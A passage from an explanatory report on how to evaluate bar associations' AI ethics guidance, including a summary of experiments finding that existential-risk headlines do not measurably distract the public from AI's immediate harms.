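Even a large survey could mislead, because states didn't choose at random when to issue their opinions. If the early states acted because local judges had just fined several lawyers, those fines would have made lawyers more careful even without an opinion, and researchers would wrongly credit the opinion. Researchers would normally check whether the two groups had followed similar trends for several years beforehand, but there is little history to check because ChatGPT was only about a year old when the first opinions came out.

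Lawyers also see guidance from outside their own state. The ABA's July 2024 opinion was available to lawyers everywhere, and a national firm may apply the strictest state's advice in all its offices. If 3 of the late states' 14 points came from lawyers reading other states' opinions, the real effect of an opinion was 9 points, and the method understates it.

The group of AI users can change too. Suppose 40 lawyers in an early state use AI and 20 of them check every citation. The bar's opinion then reassures 27 careful colleagues, who start using AI and check every citation. The share of users who check rises from 50 to 70 per cent (47 of 67), although none of the original 40 has changed. Surveying the same lawyers twice would reveal this.

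Lawyers who have read an ethics opinion know what they are supposed to say in a survey. Court records avoid that problem, but an opinion may also prompt judges to look harder for fake citations. States that issued opinions early would then record more cases, and the guidance would seem to have led lawyers to file more fake citations.

### Would warnings about catastrophe distract from everyday errors?

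The guidance barely mentioned loss of control, so it can't have taught members much about it. If it influenced their views on AI safety, it probably did so by treating the subject as outside their professional responsibilities, but nobody has measured that effect. The University of Zurich's experiments with headlines tested a related claim, that talk of catastrophe makes people care less about the harm AI already does.

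Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, recruited 10,800 people for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first experiment included 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

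Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely different outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their average ratings. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and a dash means the article gives no result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
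|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, three or four would pass by chance even if none were true.

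As expected, the headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step on the five-point scale. If the headlines had also distracted people, the other three rows would be negative, but the only negative number is −0.42 in Study 2. That result narrowly missed significance after the correction (P = 0.051), and it didn't recur in the larger third study. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a large distraction effect on the public, though they don't exclude a small one.

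Lawyers and doctors have legal duties about everyday errors and see those errors at work, so they should be harder to distract from them than the public is. But they may take a warning from their own association more seriously than a headline from a stranger, so the warning could have larger effects in either direction.

The experiments also measured concern, which people can have about two things at once, but an hour of a training course that an association spends on one topic isn't available for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people think about AI, similarly argues that the findings count against distraction in individuals but leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. An association that worries about distraction should therefore look at its own budget and timetable as well as its members'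 concerns.

A bar association could also test its members directly. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes a survey that randomly assigned AI experts different passages. Three were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. The association could similarly add a paragraph on loss of control to the newsletter for a random half of its members. A month later it could send everyone a short brief containing a fake citation and see whether the two groups were equally good at finding it.
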